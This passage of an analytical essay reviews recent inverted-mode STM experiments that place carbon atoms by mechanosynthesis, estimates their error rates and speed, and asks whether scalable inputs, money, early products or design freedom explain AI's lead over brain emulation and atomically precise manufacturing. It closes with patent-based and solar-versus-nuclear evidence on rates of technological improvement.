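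Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, avoided this problem by swapping the two sides. They work at CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, and their co-authors include Freitas and Merkle. Their moving probe is a small silicon pyramid. Heating it at 1,200 °C for five minutes leaves a clean, flat terrace tens of nanometres wide at its tip. They deposit a sparse layer of tall molecules on the opposite surface. Each molecule has three legs, a rigid cage and, at the top, a pair of carbon atoms capped with an iodine atom.

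As the pyramid passes over one of these molecules, the molecule acts as the needle and images the pyramid's tip. The researchers build on the tip, using the molecules as tools. They know each tool's structure because chemists designed it, and they can inspect their work by moving to a fresh molecule.

In their first test, they pulled single hydrogen atoms off the silicon and succeeded in 27 of 28 attempts, but in seven of the 27 they removed a different atom from the one they had aimed at. In the failed attempt, a tool appears to have broken, and the next approach stripped hydrogen from a large area.

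### Placing pairs of carbon atoms

In May 2026, the same company reported that it could add carbon. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, worked in an ultra-high vacuum at 4 K, four degrees above absolute zero, on silicon with a coating of hydrogen. They transferred a pair of carbon atoms as follows:

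1. They used voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms from the build site, leaving two silicon atoms with a free bond each.
2. Away from the site, they raised the voltage until the tool lost its iodine cap, which exposed the reactive carbon pair.
3. They lined the tool up with the midpoint between the free bonds and set the voltage to zero, so that only mechanical movement would drive the reaction.
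4. They brought the two surfaces together and pulled them apart again, going 0.05 nanometres deeper each time. After each approach they took an image, and they stopped when it showed that the tool had changed.
5. They inspected the site with a fresh tool.

In their simulations, the outer carbon atom bonds to one of the silicon atoms during the approach. As the surfaces separate, the bond between the carbon pair and the tool breaks. The pair then tips over, and its free end bonds to the other silicon atom.

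They could also place a second pair beside the first, or add a pair to one already on the surface to make a chain of four carbon atoms. They measured the success rate of each step in a sequence that ends with two such chains side by side.

| Step | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place one pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair to four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% |
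| Extend the other pair to four atoms | 27 of 32 | 84% |

Multiplying these rates gives about a 70% chance that the whole eight-atom sequence succeeds. The largest pattern was an X made of nine separate pairs, or 18 carbon atoms. The longest continuous chain had four atoms, so these structures are still far from the diamond-like solids Drexler had in mind.

Much of the reliability came from preparing the surface. The hydrogen coating left the carbon fewer places to bond. When Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same tool on bare silicon in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, it deposited carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. They could control at most about five operations in a row.

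Blue and colleagues then redesigned the tool to remove silicon. They shortened its legs and replaced the germanium atom that held the carbon pair with a carbon atom, which formed a stronger bond. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 K and in all 100 at 77 K, which laboratories can reach with liquid nitrogen instead of the much more expensive liquid helium. The result shows that chemists can change what a tool does by changing its design, although even 100 successes in a row can't rule out a true failure rate of about 3%.

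### Errors and repair

If each step succeeds 93% of the time, with independent errors and no repair, a sequence of 100 steps would succeed about 0.07% of the time (0.93¹⁰⁰), or once in 1,400 attempts. All nine pairs of the X would come out right only about half the time. Assuming independence may overstate these odds, since the success rate was lowest at the most crowded site, although with only 32 attempts that could be chance.

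Repairing failed steps would greatly raise the success rate. If researchers could detect and undo every failure and then try once more, each step would fail only 0.5% of the time, when both tries failed. The full sequence of 100 steps would then succeed 61% of the time. With two extra tries per step, it would succeed 97% of the time.

The microscope can already detect many failures because it takes an image after every operation. Methods for correcting them are less developed. Blue and colleagues found a stray silicon atom on the surface and removed it with another tool, which they call a preliminary form of error correction. A misplaced carbon pair may be harder to remove, because Cowie and colleagues found that carbon pairs stayed in place for days to weeks.

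### Speed

Cowie and colleagues do not state in their main text how long a transfer takes. Their procedure requires several images per pair, and an image with this much detail usually takes minutes, so tens of minutes per pair seems plausible. Even at one pair a minute, the microscope would be 60 million times slower than one of Drexler's devices.

Some of this delay is avoidable. Researchers could take fewer images if they trusted the procedure, and software could choose and align the tools. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that can manipulate individual molecules. But automation alone is unlikely to make a laboratory microscope millions of times faster.

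Each tool molecule also carries only one carbon pair, but chemists can make vast numbers of identical tools at once by ordinary synthesis. Judging by the molecule's weight, placing a kilogram of carbon would use up about 19 kilograms of tools. The tools are therefore a fairly scalable input, while the machine that positions them is scarce.

### Has anyone confirmed the results?

As of late 2026, no independent laboratory appears to have repeated the experiments. All three papers are preprints from one company, which wants to commercialise the technology and has filed patents on parts of it. Blue and colleagues have not made their data public, although academics can request it. There has been little outside comment, though it has been favourable. Hackaday's *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM* (2026) called the carbon result a step forward, though still short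 of a molecular assembler.

The evidence is reasonably strong for work of this kind. Cowie and colleagues matched their images to simulations, ruled out known surface defects and repeated each step dozens of times or more. But they inferred the products from the images rather than identifying them directly. Replication by a second laboratory with its own equipment would be a much better check than more runs in Ottawa.

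### The feasibility dispute

Before these experiments, people had argued for decades about whether mechanosynthesis was possible. The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, who debated Drexler in print in 2003. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* summarises his two main objections. The "fat fingers" objection was that a machine would have to control too many atoms at once in too small a space. The "sticky fingers" objection was that a tool able to hold a reactive fragment would not reliably release it. Drexler replied that a machine would position a whole reactive molecule, whose shape and movement would determine which bond formed, so his designs did not need a separate finger for each atom.

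Biostasis, a cryonics website, concludes that the new experiments support Drexler on this point. Cryonics depends on hopes of future molecular repair, so the site has reason to welcome the experiments, but its conclusion seems right if the results hold up. Cowie and colleagues' tool held a carbon pair, carried it to a chosen site and released it there more than nine times out of ten, so neither of Smalley's objections can be a general law of chemistry.

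The experiments do not settle whether such reactions could support manufacturing. In 2006, the US National Academies reviewed Drexler's calculations and found no specific flaw, but did not consider them a reliable basis for prediction. They said that the range of possible reactions, the error rates, the speed and the energy efficiency of such a system "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and recommended experiments to find out. Twenty years later, researchers have measured error rates for a few reactions involving carbon, silicon and hydrogen. They have not shown anything close to a useful speed, and the efficiency of a complete factory is still theoretical.

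Other critics accepted more of Drexler's chemistry than Smalley did. Philip Moriarty, a physicist who had worked on mechanosynthesis, told Open Philanthropy that molecular manufacturing would be feasible only with a limited range of materials. Drexler may not disagree, because he also discusses a limited range and says he does not propose a universal assembler.

Drexler blamed slow progress on a lack of agreement about feasibility and about which route to take, while the physicist Richard Jones mostly blamed the difficulty of the science, although he acknowledged that ambitious projects struggled to get funding. The 2026 results fit both accounts. A company with a large team and government money got further than earlier efforts, but it has still joined only four carbon atoms in a row.

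Drexler and Chris Phoenix, another advocate of the technology, also told Open Philanthropy that a version capable of changing society might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement about the route. That decade is nearly over, but the field got neither the investment nor the agreement they had in mind, so their forecast was never properly tested.

### Before and after the first factory

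A factory that could copy itself would make production highly scalable. If a single device and its copies doubled in number every 10,000 seconds, there would be 2.25 × 10¹⁵ of them after 51 doublings, in just under six days. The Nanofactory Collaboration expects the main raw material to be a simple hydrocarbon such as natural gas or propane, which is already cheap and plentiful. Electricity, cooling and faulty copies would slow this growth, perhaps by a lot. But even if each doubling took a month, the same growth would take just over four years.

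None of this helps anyone build the first device. A very small one might weigh 10⁻¹⁵ grams and be about 100 nanometres wide. Made of carbon, it would contain about 50 million atoms, or 25 million pairs. A microscope placing one pair a minute, with no mistakes, would take 48 years to build it.

Buying more microscopes would not solve this problem. Twenty-five million microscopes could place 25 million pairs in a minute, but each pair would be on a different piece of silicon. To build one object together, the microscopes would have to make separate parts, which something would then have to detach and join with atomic precision. That is the second capability on the Nanofactory Collaboration's list, and the Ottawa experiments have not demonstrated it.

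More microscopes would speed up the research, because laboratories could test different tools and reactions in parallel. But researchers have to design, synthesise and test each new tool before designing the next, so each trial takes much longer than the transfer itself. There is also little outside demand for a machine that places carbon pairs one by one. The best prospect for such demand may be quantum electronics, where researchers already use scanning tunnelling microscopes to place single atoms in silicon. A quantum device could be valuable even if it needed only a few precisely placed atoms, so the field might pay for better microscopes long before anyone could build a kilogram of material this way.

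Predicting when atomically precise manufacturing will arrive depends on the inputs developers need before the factory exists. They can already buy computer simulations and tool molecules in bulk, but they have no comparable supply of machines that can position the tools. A forecaster who looked only at the finished factory would expect the technology to spread faster than almost any other. Freitas and Merkle's 2004 forecast also looked only at the finished machine.

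### Machines that assemble themselves

Drexler himself came to favour a different route, which might provide those machines in bulk. In *Integrated nanosystems for directed assembly of diverse atomically precise building blocks* (2015), a presentation to a US Department of Energy workshop, he proposed making simple positioning devices from proteins or DNA. Strands of either can fold and join by themselves in a liquid, so a chemist could make enormous numbers of devices in one batch. If each device were about 100 nanometres wide, a gram would contain roughly 10¹⁵ of them.

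Each device would work a little like a 3D printer. Light-driven motors would move a tool to chosen points on the product to make those points reactive. Building blocks about a nanometre wide would then drift in from the surrounding liquid and bond there. Drexler suggested that a gram of devices might produce grams of material a day. The devices would not have to copy themselves, because ordinary chemistry would make many of them in parallel from the start.

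The blocks are large because heat makes smaller ones harder to place accurately. At room temperature a device constantly jitters, and softer devices jitter more. Drexler calculated that with sites a nanometre apart, a stiffness of about 0.25 newtons per metre would keep placement errors below one in 10¹⁴. The necessary stiffness rises with the inverse square of the spacing, so sites a tenth of a nanometre apart would need a device a hundred times as stiff. The Ottawa group partly avoids this problem by working at 4 K, where the same device would jitter about a ninth as much.

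Drexler planned to use the soft devices to build stiffer ones, and those to build still stiffer ones, until the machines could handle individual small molecules. Jones also thought soft materials were the more promising place to start, but he doubted they could lead to the hard machinery of *Nanosystems*. In 2015 the plan was only a sketch, and Drexler's list of remaining work included the motors, the frames and the chemistry of the building blocks. Researchers could manufacture a completed design by the gram, but they would first have to get all three to work together in one device.

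## Did scalable inputs cause AI's lead, or do other explanations fit as well?

AI developers could buy chips and copy text in bulk, while nobody can yet buy a recording of a whole mouse brain or a machine that joins molecular parts. That difference fits the order in which the technologies have advanced. But AI researchers also had some very good ideas, far more money than their rivals, products to sell along the way, and complete freedom over how their systems work. Any of these might explain the lead as well as the inputs do.

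### Money

Perhaps AI got further simply because people spent more on it. The gap in spending is certainly large enough.

| Field | Money | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $720–740 billion in 2026 | Planned capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, some of it unrelated to AI |
| Brain emulation | About $0.5 billion a year over the past 20 years | Basic neuroscience worldwide, most of it not aimed at emulation |
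| Atomically precise manufacturing | About $0.8 million in 2013 | Revenue of two non-profits devoted to the technology |

These figures aren't quite comparable, because the AI figure covers buildings and equipment but not researchers' salaries. The neuroscience figure comes from *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), which gives no source for it, and it looks low. The American BRAIN Initiative, which began in 2014, was expected to cost $3 billion over ten years, according to Inference, an online science review. The European Union's Human Brain Project received €607 million over roughly the same decade. Those two programmes alone would make up nearly three quarters of the supposed world total. But even if the real total were ten times as high, the four companies would still be spending more than a hundred times as much.

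For atomically precise manufacturing, Open Philanthropy listed 2013 revenues of $814,135 for the Foresight Institute and $2,194 for the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing. The American government budgeted more than $1.5 billion for nanotechnology in 2015, but nobody was running a focused effort to build the kind of factory Drexler described. Richard Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years would significantly enlarge the field, an amount the four companies now spend in about two hours. The figures for atomically precise manufacturing are old, and the company behind the Ottawa experiments has since brought in more money.

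AI also has far more staff. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 if neighbouring parts of neuroscience, hardware and software are included. OpenAI alone has several thousand employees. The estimate of 500 is uncertain, because the short summary of the same research describes everyone in the field as fitting in "a single workshop room", which suggests a much smaller number.

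Higher spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth in training compute since 2020, so without that extra spending, today's models would still be many years away.

The order of events fits this explanation less well, because AI's early breakthroughs were cheap. AlexNet was trained on two gaming cards. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) compares two experiments in which a neural network learned to recognise cats. Google's used 16,000 CPU cores in 2012, and a year later another group solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. Even GPT-3 cost only an estimated $12 million to train in 2020. Companies began spending tens of billions after that, when scaling laws gave them a rough idea of what a larger model would achieve. So the largest investments came after there was evidence that AI could scale, and then helped it scale further.

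AI had also received generous funding before, but that funding produced much less. In the 1980s, the American military's research agency, DARPA, paid for the Connection Machine, and Japan ran its Fifth Generation computer project. According to Hooker, both were geared towards programs that reasoned with logical rules and suited neural networks poorly. The Connection Machine's maker went bankrupt after the DARPA money ran out. The funders had bought parallel computers, but AI researchers had no method that improved much with more of them.

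### What the Human Brain Project bought

If money was the main cause of AI's lead, a large grant should have moved a slower field forward. The Human Brain Project is the closest test of this. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* reports that the neuroscientist Henry Markram promised a computer simulation of a human brain within ten years in a 2009 lecture. The European Union launched the project in 2013 with Markram as director, and it ended ten years later without simulating a whole human brain.

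The Human Brain Project received €607 million of a promised €1 billion, including €406 million from the EU, according to *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, a 2023 Scientific American article reprinted from Nature. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole €607 million as EU funding. That is wrong, because the project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* gives the same total as "including partner contributions".

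The money paid for three-dimensional maps of about 200 brain regions and a computing platform called EBRAINS, where scientists share data and run simulations. It also paid for a detailed map of one part of the hippocampus, with about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses. Researchers can make all of these from dead tissue, scans and supercomputers. They could not buy a recording of every neuron in a living mammal's brain, because no method for making one existed. The inputs explanation predicts that money will speed up the steps that have scalable inputs and do little for the others, as happened here.

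But someone who thinks money matters most has good reasons to reject the test. The project was badly run for part of its life. In 2014, Markram and his two fellow executives cut much of its research on cognition, and a network of 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists signed a letter of protest, and the next year the board disbanded the three-person executive. Laboratories competed for grants in each of four phases, and Scientific American reports that both organisers and critics complained that the work was fragmented. The project was also never really an attempt at emulation if, as Pipa and colleagues say, its specific objective was to build shared computing infrastructure, which it did.

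The Human Brain Project's budget was also smaller than it sounds. Spread over 500 scientists and ten years, it comes to about €120,000 per person per year, which would pay for salaries and ordinary laboratory costs but not for a large number of microscopes. The Wellcome Trust's 2023 estimate for mapping a single mouse brain was at least ten times the project's entire budget. The project therefore shows that several hundred million euros spent on a disputed goal was not enough, but it is weak evidence about what AI-sized budgets would have done.

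The funding plan in *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* is a better guide, because people seeking money have no reason to understate what it could buy. The paper proposes the same sequence as Schons, from very small brains to mice and then people, so that researchers can learn from the small brains which structures matter and how much data a good model needs before scaling up to mammals. More money would shorten each stage, but the stages would still have to happen in order.

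### Something to sell

AI is useful even when it isn't very good. A speech recogniser that makes mistakes can still save typing, and a mediocre translation is often better than none. Developers could therefore fund AI from sales long before it matched human performance. On this view, the decisive difference between AI and the other technologies was commercial.

Hooker's history supports this explanation. Engineers built several chips for neural networks in the late 1980s and the 1990s, but without a consumer market the chips had too few users to be commercially viable. A new generation of chips typically cost $30–80 million and took two to three years to develop, so a small community of researchers could not keep paying for improvements. Once neural networks became profitable, large companies and start-ups began designing chips specifically for them.

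A partial emulation has few customers. A simulated fly that responds to sugar may interest neuroscientists, but it can't do office work. Schons expects emulations to be valuable mainly as scientific tools, for instance for trying some mental-health experiments digitally before running them on living subjects. His team lists a study of the potential market size among the projects that still need funding.

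Work on brain models has still produced some early products. Pipa and colleagues count 12 spin-off companies and 92 patent filings from the Human Brain Project. A trial in 11 French hospitals recruited 356 people with epilepsy to test whether a computer model built from a patient's brain scans could help surgeons find where seizures begin. But such scans are far too coarse to show single neurons, so success would create demand for better scans and surgery planning, and only indirectly for emulation.

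Early products probably explain much of the investment in AI since 2012. They explain less of AI's lead over biotechnology, which has also had products to sell since the 1980s, starting with human insulin made by bacteria. Drug companies have since earned a lot of money and spent much of it on research, but each new drug still has to go through years of trials.

In the 1980s, AI companies sold expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to tasks such as diagnosing faults. The income could pay for more rules, but people had to interview experts and write each rule down, and this didn't get much cheaper with practice. Sales speed up a technology most when its makers can spend the money on whatever is holding them back. After 2012, AI developers could do that by buying chips. Early products and scalable inputs therefore seem to have made each other more valuable, and a forecaster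 who ignored either would have missed much of the reason for AI's lead.

### Any design that works

AI developers can use any mechanism that performs well, whereas an emulation has to reproduce one that already exists. Schons compares AI to an aeroplane, which flies with jet engines and a metal frame instead of feathers and flapping wings.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary didn't mention, it would probably make one up. A true emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that it had none. The imitation might be good enough for most commercial purposes, but it would not count as emulation.

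This strictness makes emulation much harder. Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing brain simulations on ten dimensions, and none did well on all of them. Some of the features they looked for do not appear in any simulation. An AI developer can leave out a feature of the brain that is hard to measure and see whether the program works anyway.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose there are ten possible designs for an AI, each with an independent 10% chance of working. At least one will work 65% of the time. Now suppose an emulation requires ten pieces of biological knowledge, and researchers have an independent 90% chance of obtaining each. They will obtain all ten only 35% of the time. The AI developers are nearly twice as likely to succeed, even though each of their attempts has much worse odds.

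Freedom of design can't be the whole explanation, because AI researchers had it from the 1950s and still made slow progress for decades. Nanotechnologists also have much of this freedom, but it hasn't yet produced a factory that places molecules correctly. Drexler could switch from diamond-like machinery to proteins and DNA because such a factory would count as a success whatever it was made of.

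The more serious problem for the inputs explanation is that AI's inputs may have been scalable because developers were free to change their designs. They gave up recurrent networks for transformers largely because transformers made better use of the cheap parallel chips they already had. Neuroscientists who want to emulate a brain can't choose a design that is easier to record. If so, scalable inputs were still how AI got ahead, but a forecaster might have done better by asking how free each field was to change its design.

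### Methods and chips

One objection is that scalability belongs to particular methods, not to AI as a whole. The scarce input for an expert system in 1985 was human experts' time, which couldn't be scaled up like the chips and text that large language models mainly use. On this view, AI took off because researchers first found methods that could use cheap compute, so the cause was those ideas rather than the scalable inputs.

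Hooker's essay complicates this, because in her account ideas often couldn't succeed until the hardware was available. She uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are her main example of an idea that kept failing to catch on. By her dates, researchers invented backpropagation in 1963 and then reinvented it twice. By 1989 they were using it to train convolutional networks, the type of image-recognition network that AlexNet is. But the field took about three decades to accept deep networks as a promising direction.

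Ordinary processors were a large part of the problem. They can carry out almost any list of instructions, but data must travel between processor and memory through a single narrow channel. A processor training a deep network therefore spent much of its time waiting for data. Researchers pointed out in the early 1980s that neural networks would need massive parallelism. Hooker calls it a "fluke" that gaming chips eventually provided it.

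Software also held neural networks back. Most AI students before the mid-1990s learned LISP or Prolog, languages well suited to logical rules. Programming a neural network in either was cumbersome, and convenient tools for it didn't become common until the 2000s.

Chips that work well for one method can be a poor input for another. Hooker describes capsule networks, which were designed to fix some weaknesses of convolutional networks, such as their trouble with rotated objects. Capsule networks run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and other chips built to multiply large tables of numbers. They might have failed anyway, and Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Her examples are also ones where the mismatch is already known. The cat experiments are stronger evidence, since changing the hardware let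 researchers do the same task with a tiny fraction of the processors.

Methods and chips have since adapted to each other. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers depend on hardware but can also influence it, by writing programs for chips that are not yet widely available and so creating a market for them. The current fit between AI and its chips is therefore less a matter of luck than it was in 2012, but it may also be harder to switch to methods that need different chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that hardware designed for transformers could lead developers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which might be better in the long run.

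AI needed both the right method and the right hardware. Backpropagation was known for decades before suitable chips existed, and recurrent networks could not make full use of those chips when they arrived. A forecaster should therefore score the scalability of a particular method on particular hardware. This is a problem for the strong claim, which ranks whole technologies, because "AI" would get a low score in 1985 and a high one in 2020. A confident score may also be possible only after someone has found the right method, when much of the uncertainty is already gone.

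### Scoring the inputs in 2005

Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005, when the computing trends he relied on were already well known. A forecaster trying to score each technology's inputs that year would have had the following evidence.

| Input | Evidence in 2005 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for AI | The price had fallen for decades | It kept falling, and spending rose even faster |
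| Parallel chips for AI | Earlier parallel computers had disappointed, and researchers had only just begun to run neural networks on GPUs | GPUs became the standard hardware for AI |
| Text for AI | Translation programs learned from large collections of text, but few people expected text to teach a program general skills | Language models learned a wide range of skills from it |
| Recordings of living brains | Biologists had mapped the worm's connections in 1986, but nobody had emulated the worm | Recordings of whole brains are still missing |
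| Machines that place molecules | Nobody sold one | Nobody sells one |

A careful forecaster could have got the last two rows right. The worm was already a clear warning about emulation, though easy to overlook. Schons notes in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that the Blue Brain Project, an attempt to simulate a rodent brain, began that same year. The Human Brain Project later took over related goals. Someone impressed by Blue Brain's supercomputers might have thought that emulation, like AI, depended mostly on compute.

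AI would have been harder to score. The forecaster would have had to guess that graphics chips would suit neural networks, that neural networks would beat the other methods, and that they would learn so much from ordinary text. In 1998, Bostrom picked computing power as the key input but doubted that backpropagation would scale. A sensible forecaster in 2005 might have put AI slightly ahead, though not confidently, because cheap computing was bound to help somehow.

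Even in 2020, an expert who had thought hard about why hardware matters could underestimate what more of it would do. Hooker noted that one image-recognition network had almost twice as many parameters as its predecessor but was less than two percentage points more accurate. She compared trying to reach human-like intelligence with ever larger networks to building "a ladder to the moon". She offered this as a reason to explore other approaches, not as a claim that neural networks would fail. Developers have since used thousands of times as much compute, and their models have kept improving.

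Hindsight also affects the choice of test. Anyone who now lists what makes an input scalable already knows about GPUs and web text, and will tend to choose properties those inputs have. A forecaster in 2005 might have given more weight to how well scientists understood the goal, and emulation would have scored well on that.

The money rule is no easier to apply in advance. A forecaster who compared budgets by their labels might have backed nanotechnology, which got its own American federal programme in the early 2000s. Hardly any of the programme's money went towards molecular factories, but the forecaster could not have known this from the label alone.

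### How much one case proves

Suppose the input rule predicts that the technology with the most scalable inputs will arrive first, and the money rule predicts that the best-funded one will. The following percentages are made up to illustrate the reasoning.

Suppose the input rule gave AI a 90% chance of coming first and the money rule gave it 80%. AI's lead would then favour the input rule by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125 to 1. Someone who had thought the two rules equally likely would become 53% confident in the input rule. A random guess among the three technologies would give AI a one-in-three chance. Compared with that guess, AI's lead would favour the input rule by 2.7 to 1, and someone who had thought the two equally likely would become 73% confident in the input rule. AI's lead is therefore some evidence that the order was not random, but almost no evidence that inputs mattered more than money.

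Even this overstates the support for the input rule, because the 90% assumes that the forecaster scored AI's inputs correctly. If a forecaster honestly applying the input rule in 2005 would have given AI only a 60% chance, and the money rule still gave it 80%, the result would favour the money rule by 1.33 to 1. There is also only one result so far, since nobody knows yet whether emulation or atomically precise manufacturing will come second.

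More cases would help only slowly if both rules usually make the same prediction. At 1.125 to 1 per case, it would take 20 independent cases to favour the input rule by 10 to 1. Cases where the rules disagree are much more useful, such as a poorly funded technology with scalable inputs competing against a well-funded one without them. If the eventual winner had a 70% chance under the input rule and 30% under the money rule, three such cases would favour the input rule by more than 12 to 1, provided they were independent. Solar cells and computer chips are not fully independent, because both benefited from progress in processing silicon, so together they should count as less than two cases.

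## Does the pattern hold among other technologies?

AI's lead over its old rivals is only one case, but engineers and economists have tracked many other technologies for decades. Nobody appears to have scored a broad set of them on how scalable their inputs were. The available statistics cover related properties, such as how strongly the parts of a design affect one another or how small each unit of a product is, so some of the evidence has to come from comparing individual technologies.

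### Improvement rates from patents

*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) is the widest survey. It sorts about five million American patents from 1976 to 2015 into 1,757 technology domains, each with at least 100 patents that share a class in the American patent system and another in the international one. Its estimates of yearly improvement range from 1.9% for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8% for managing computer networks.

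These are mostly not measurements of performance, because reliable measurements exist for only about 30 technologies. Singh and colleagues inferred the rest from citations:

1. They calculated each patent's centrality, which is how often it lies on a chain of citations connecting earlier patents to later ones.
2. They compared this score with the patent's scores in 1,000 shuffled versions of the citation network, because patents in some fields and years collect more citations than others. They then ranked each patent from 0 to 1 among those of the same year.
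3. They fitted a formula linking average centrality to yearly improvement in the 30 measured technologies.
4. They applied the formula to all 1,757 domains.

Apart from a correction factor, the formula is K = e^(6.217X − 4.974), where X is a domain's average centrality and K is its yearly rate of improvement. A centrality of 0.5 gives 15% a year and 0.6 gives 29%, so a small difference in citations nearly doubles the estimate. Because K is a continuous growth rate, performance doubles every 0.69/K years.

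| Domain | Estimated rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Network management | 228.8% | Under 4 months |
| Semiconductor devices | 42.6% | 1.6 years |
| Batteries and fuel cells | 13.3% | 5.2 years |
| Pharmaceuticals | 7.1% | 9.8 years |
| Enzymatic methods for making and detecting biological molecules | 5.6% | 12 years |
| Candles | 2.8% | 25 years |

The twenty fastest-improving domains all involve software. About 60% of the computing and communications domains had estimated improvement rates above 36.5% a year, the figure for computer chips, compared with about 6% of the others. The inputs explanation would predict this, since programmers can copy a program for almost nothing, test a change in minutes and run it on hardware that other industries have paid to improve. But programmers also deliberately keep the parts of a program separate, and Singh and colleagues suggest that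 this modularity explains why software improves so fast. They measured neither modularity nor the scalability of inputs, so their survey cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

Singh and colleagues also used the number of patents in a domain as a rough measure of research effort, and it explained only about 2% of the variation in improvement rates. This is weak evidence against the view that the best-funded technologies improve fastest, because a patent count does not show how much each invention cost. A single drug patent, for example, can lead to a billion dollars of clinical trials.

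The ranking of domains is more believable than the exact rates. In earlier work on measured technologies, centrality had a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of the improvement rate, which leaves about a third of the variation unexplained. The top estimates are far outside the range of most measured rates. Ten years at 228.8% would make network management about nine billion times better, which seems implausible by any measure.

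### Parts that affect one another

Subarna Basnet and Christopher Magee, two engineers at MIT, tested whether technologies improve more slowly when a change to one part affects many others, as the model by McNerney and colleagues predicts. Their own model, which Basnet and Magee (2016) set out in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, is

improvement rate = (A/d) × K

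Here d is the number of parts that a typical change affects, and A measures how strongly performance depends on a dimension that engineers can alter, such as the size of a furnace. K is the rate at which new working ideas appear. Doubling d halves the rate of improvement. The model assumes that K is the same for every technology, so it does not allow for some fields' inputs growing faster than others'.

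There is a physical reason to expect d to differ between technologies. A computer chip handles information at very low power, so designers can make its components almost independent of one another. The parts of a machine that carries a lot of power can't be this independent, because they have to match for the power to pass efficiently. Waste heat and other side effects can also take up much of the engineers' time. Chips and software would therefore have an advantage even if every field had the same inputs.

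In *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions* (2016), Basnet and Magee tested the prediction by counting words in patents. (They published a version in 2017 as *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*.) They chose six words that inventors use when one part of a design causes trouble for another: "prevent", "undesirable", "requirement", "fail", "disadvantage" and "overcome". They rejected "problem" because 42% of its uses had nothing to do with such interactions. They counted the six words in the 100 most-cited patents for each of 27 technologies, whose measured improvement rates ranged from 3% to 65% a year.

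Technologies with fewer of these words tended to improve faster. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, which accounts for about 31% of the variation. If there were no real connection, a correlation that strong would appear about once in 500 tests. In 20 random groups of 14 technologies, the correlation stayed between 0.41 and 0.81. But these groups all came from the same 27 technologies, so they don't show whether the pattern holds for new ones.

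It is also unclear how well the words measure complexity. Aircraft had the highest count, as one would expect, but CT and MRI scanners had some of the lowest, even though Basnet and Magee give MRI machines as an example of a complex product elsewhere in the paper. They had to leave out genome sequencing because its patents contain so many chemical formulas.

The test is evidence that design complexity is one cause of slow progress, but it measures designs rather than inputs. The two are related because teams can improve different parts at the same time only if those parts do not interfere much with each other, so extra staff and equipment are more useful when a design is modular.

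### Solar panels and nuclear plants

Solar and nuclear power make a good comparison because both produce electricity and they began at about the same time. In 1954, Bell Labs demonstrated the first practical silicon solar cell, and a Soviet reactor at Obninsk became the first to supply electricity to a grid. The cost of solar power has since fallen more than a thousandfold, while nuclear plants have become more expensive to build in several countries.

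One difference is the size of each unit. A gigawatt of nuclear power can come from a single reactor, but a gigawatt of solar needs more than two million panels of 450 watts each. *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) compared energy technologies by unit size. Those with smaller units tended to fall in cost more with each doubling of experience, and unit size explained 33% of the variation. Technologies with cheaper units also tended to spread faster, though unit cost explained only 22% of the variation in how long they took to go from 1% to 50% of their market. Wilson and colleagues point out that cars are an exception, since they are fairly small but spread slowly because they needed roads and new habits.

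Small units make new ideas faster to test. Solar manufacturers can change a step on a production line and soon have thousands of panels to test. A nuclear plant can take ten years from the first study to operation, so testing a new idea can also take ten years, as Climateer's *Which Technologies Have Learning Curves?* points out.

In *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (2020), Abhishek Malhotra and Tobias Schmidt attribute the difference to design complexity and the need for customisation. A solar panel has few components and looks much the same in India as in Switzerland. A nuclear plant has many components that affect one another, and its builders adapt it to the site and to national regulations. Customisation slows progress because much of what engineers learn on one project may be useless on the next. Makers of standard products can learn from production worldwide. *The structure of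 technological learning* (2026) gives the example of lithium-ion battery packs, whose falling cost it attributes to better manufacturing, regardless of where the packs are used.

A simple product can still need a complicated manufacturing process, which may help it get cheaper. Schmidt told the journalist David Roberts, in *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, that making a solar panel takes hundreds of steps, each of which someone can improve, while a stone axe takes perhaps five, which leaves little to improve. *How quickly can sodium-ion learn?* (2024) similarly found that in lithium-ion batteries, complex steps such as making cathodes tended to get cheaper faster than simple ones such as making metal foil. The paper does not clearly define complexity or properly test the link, and leaves both to future work.

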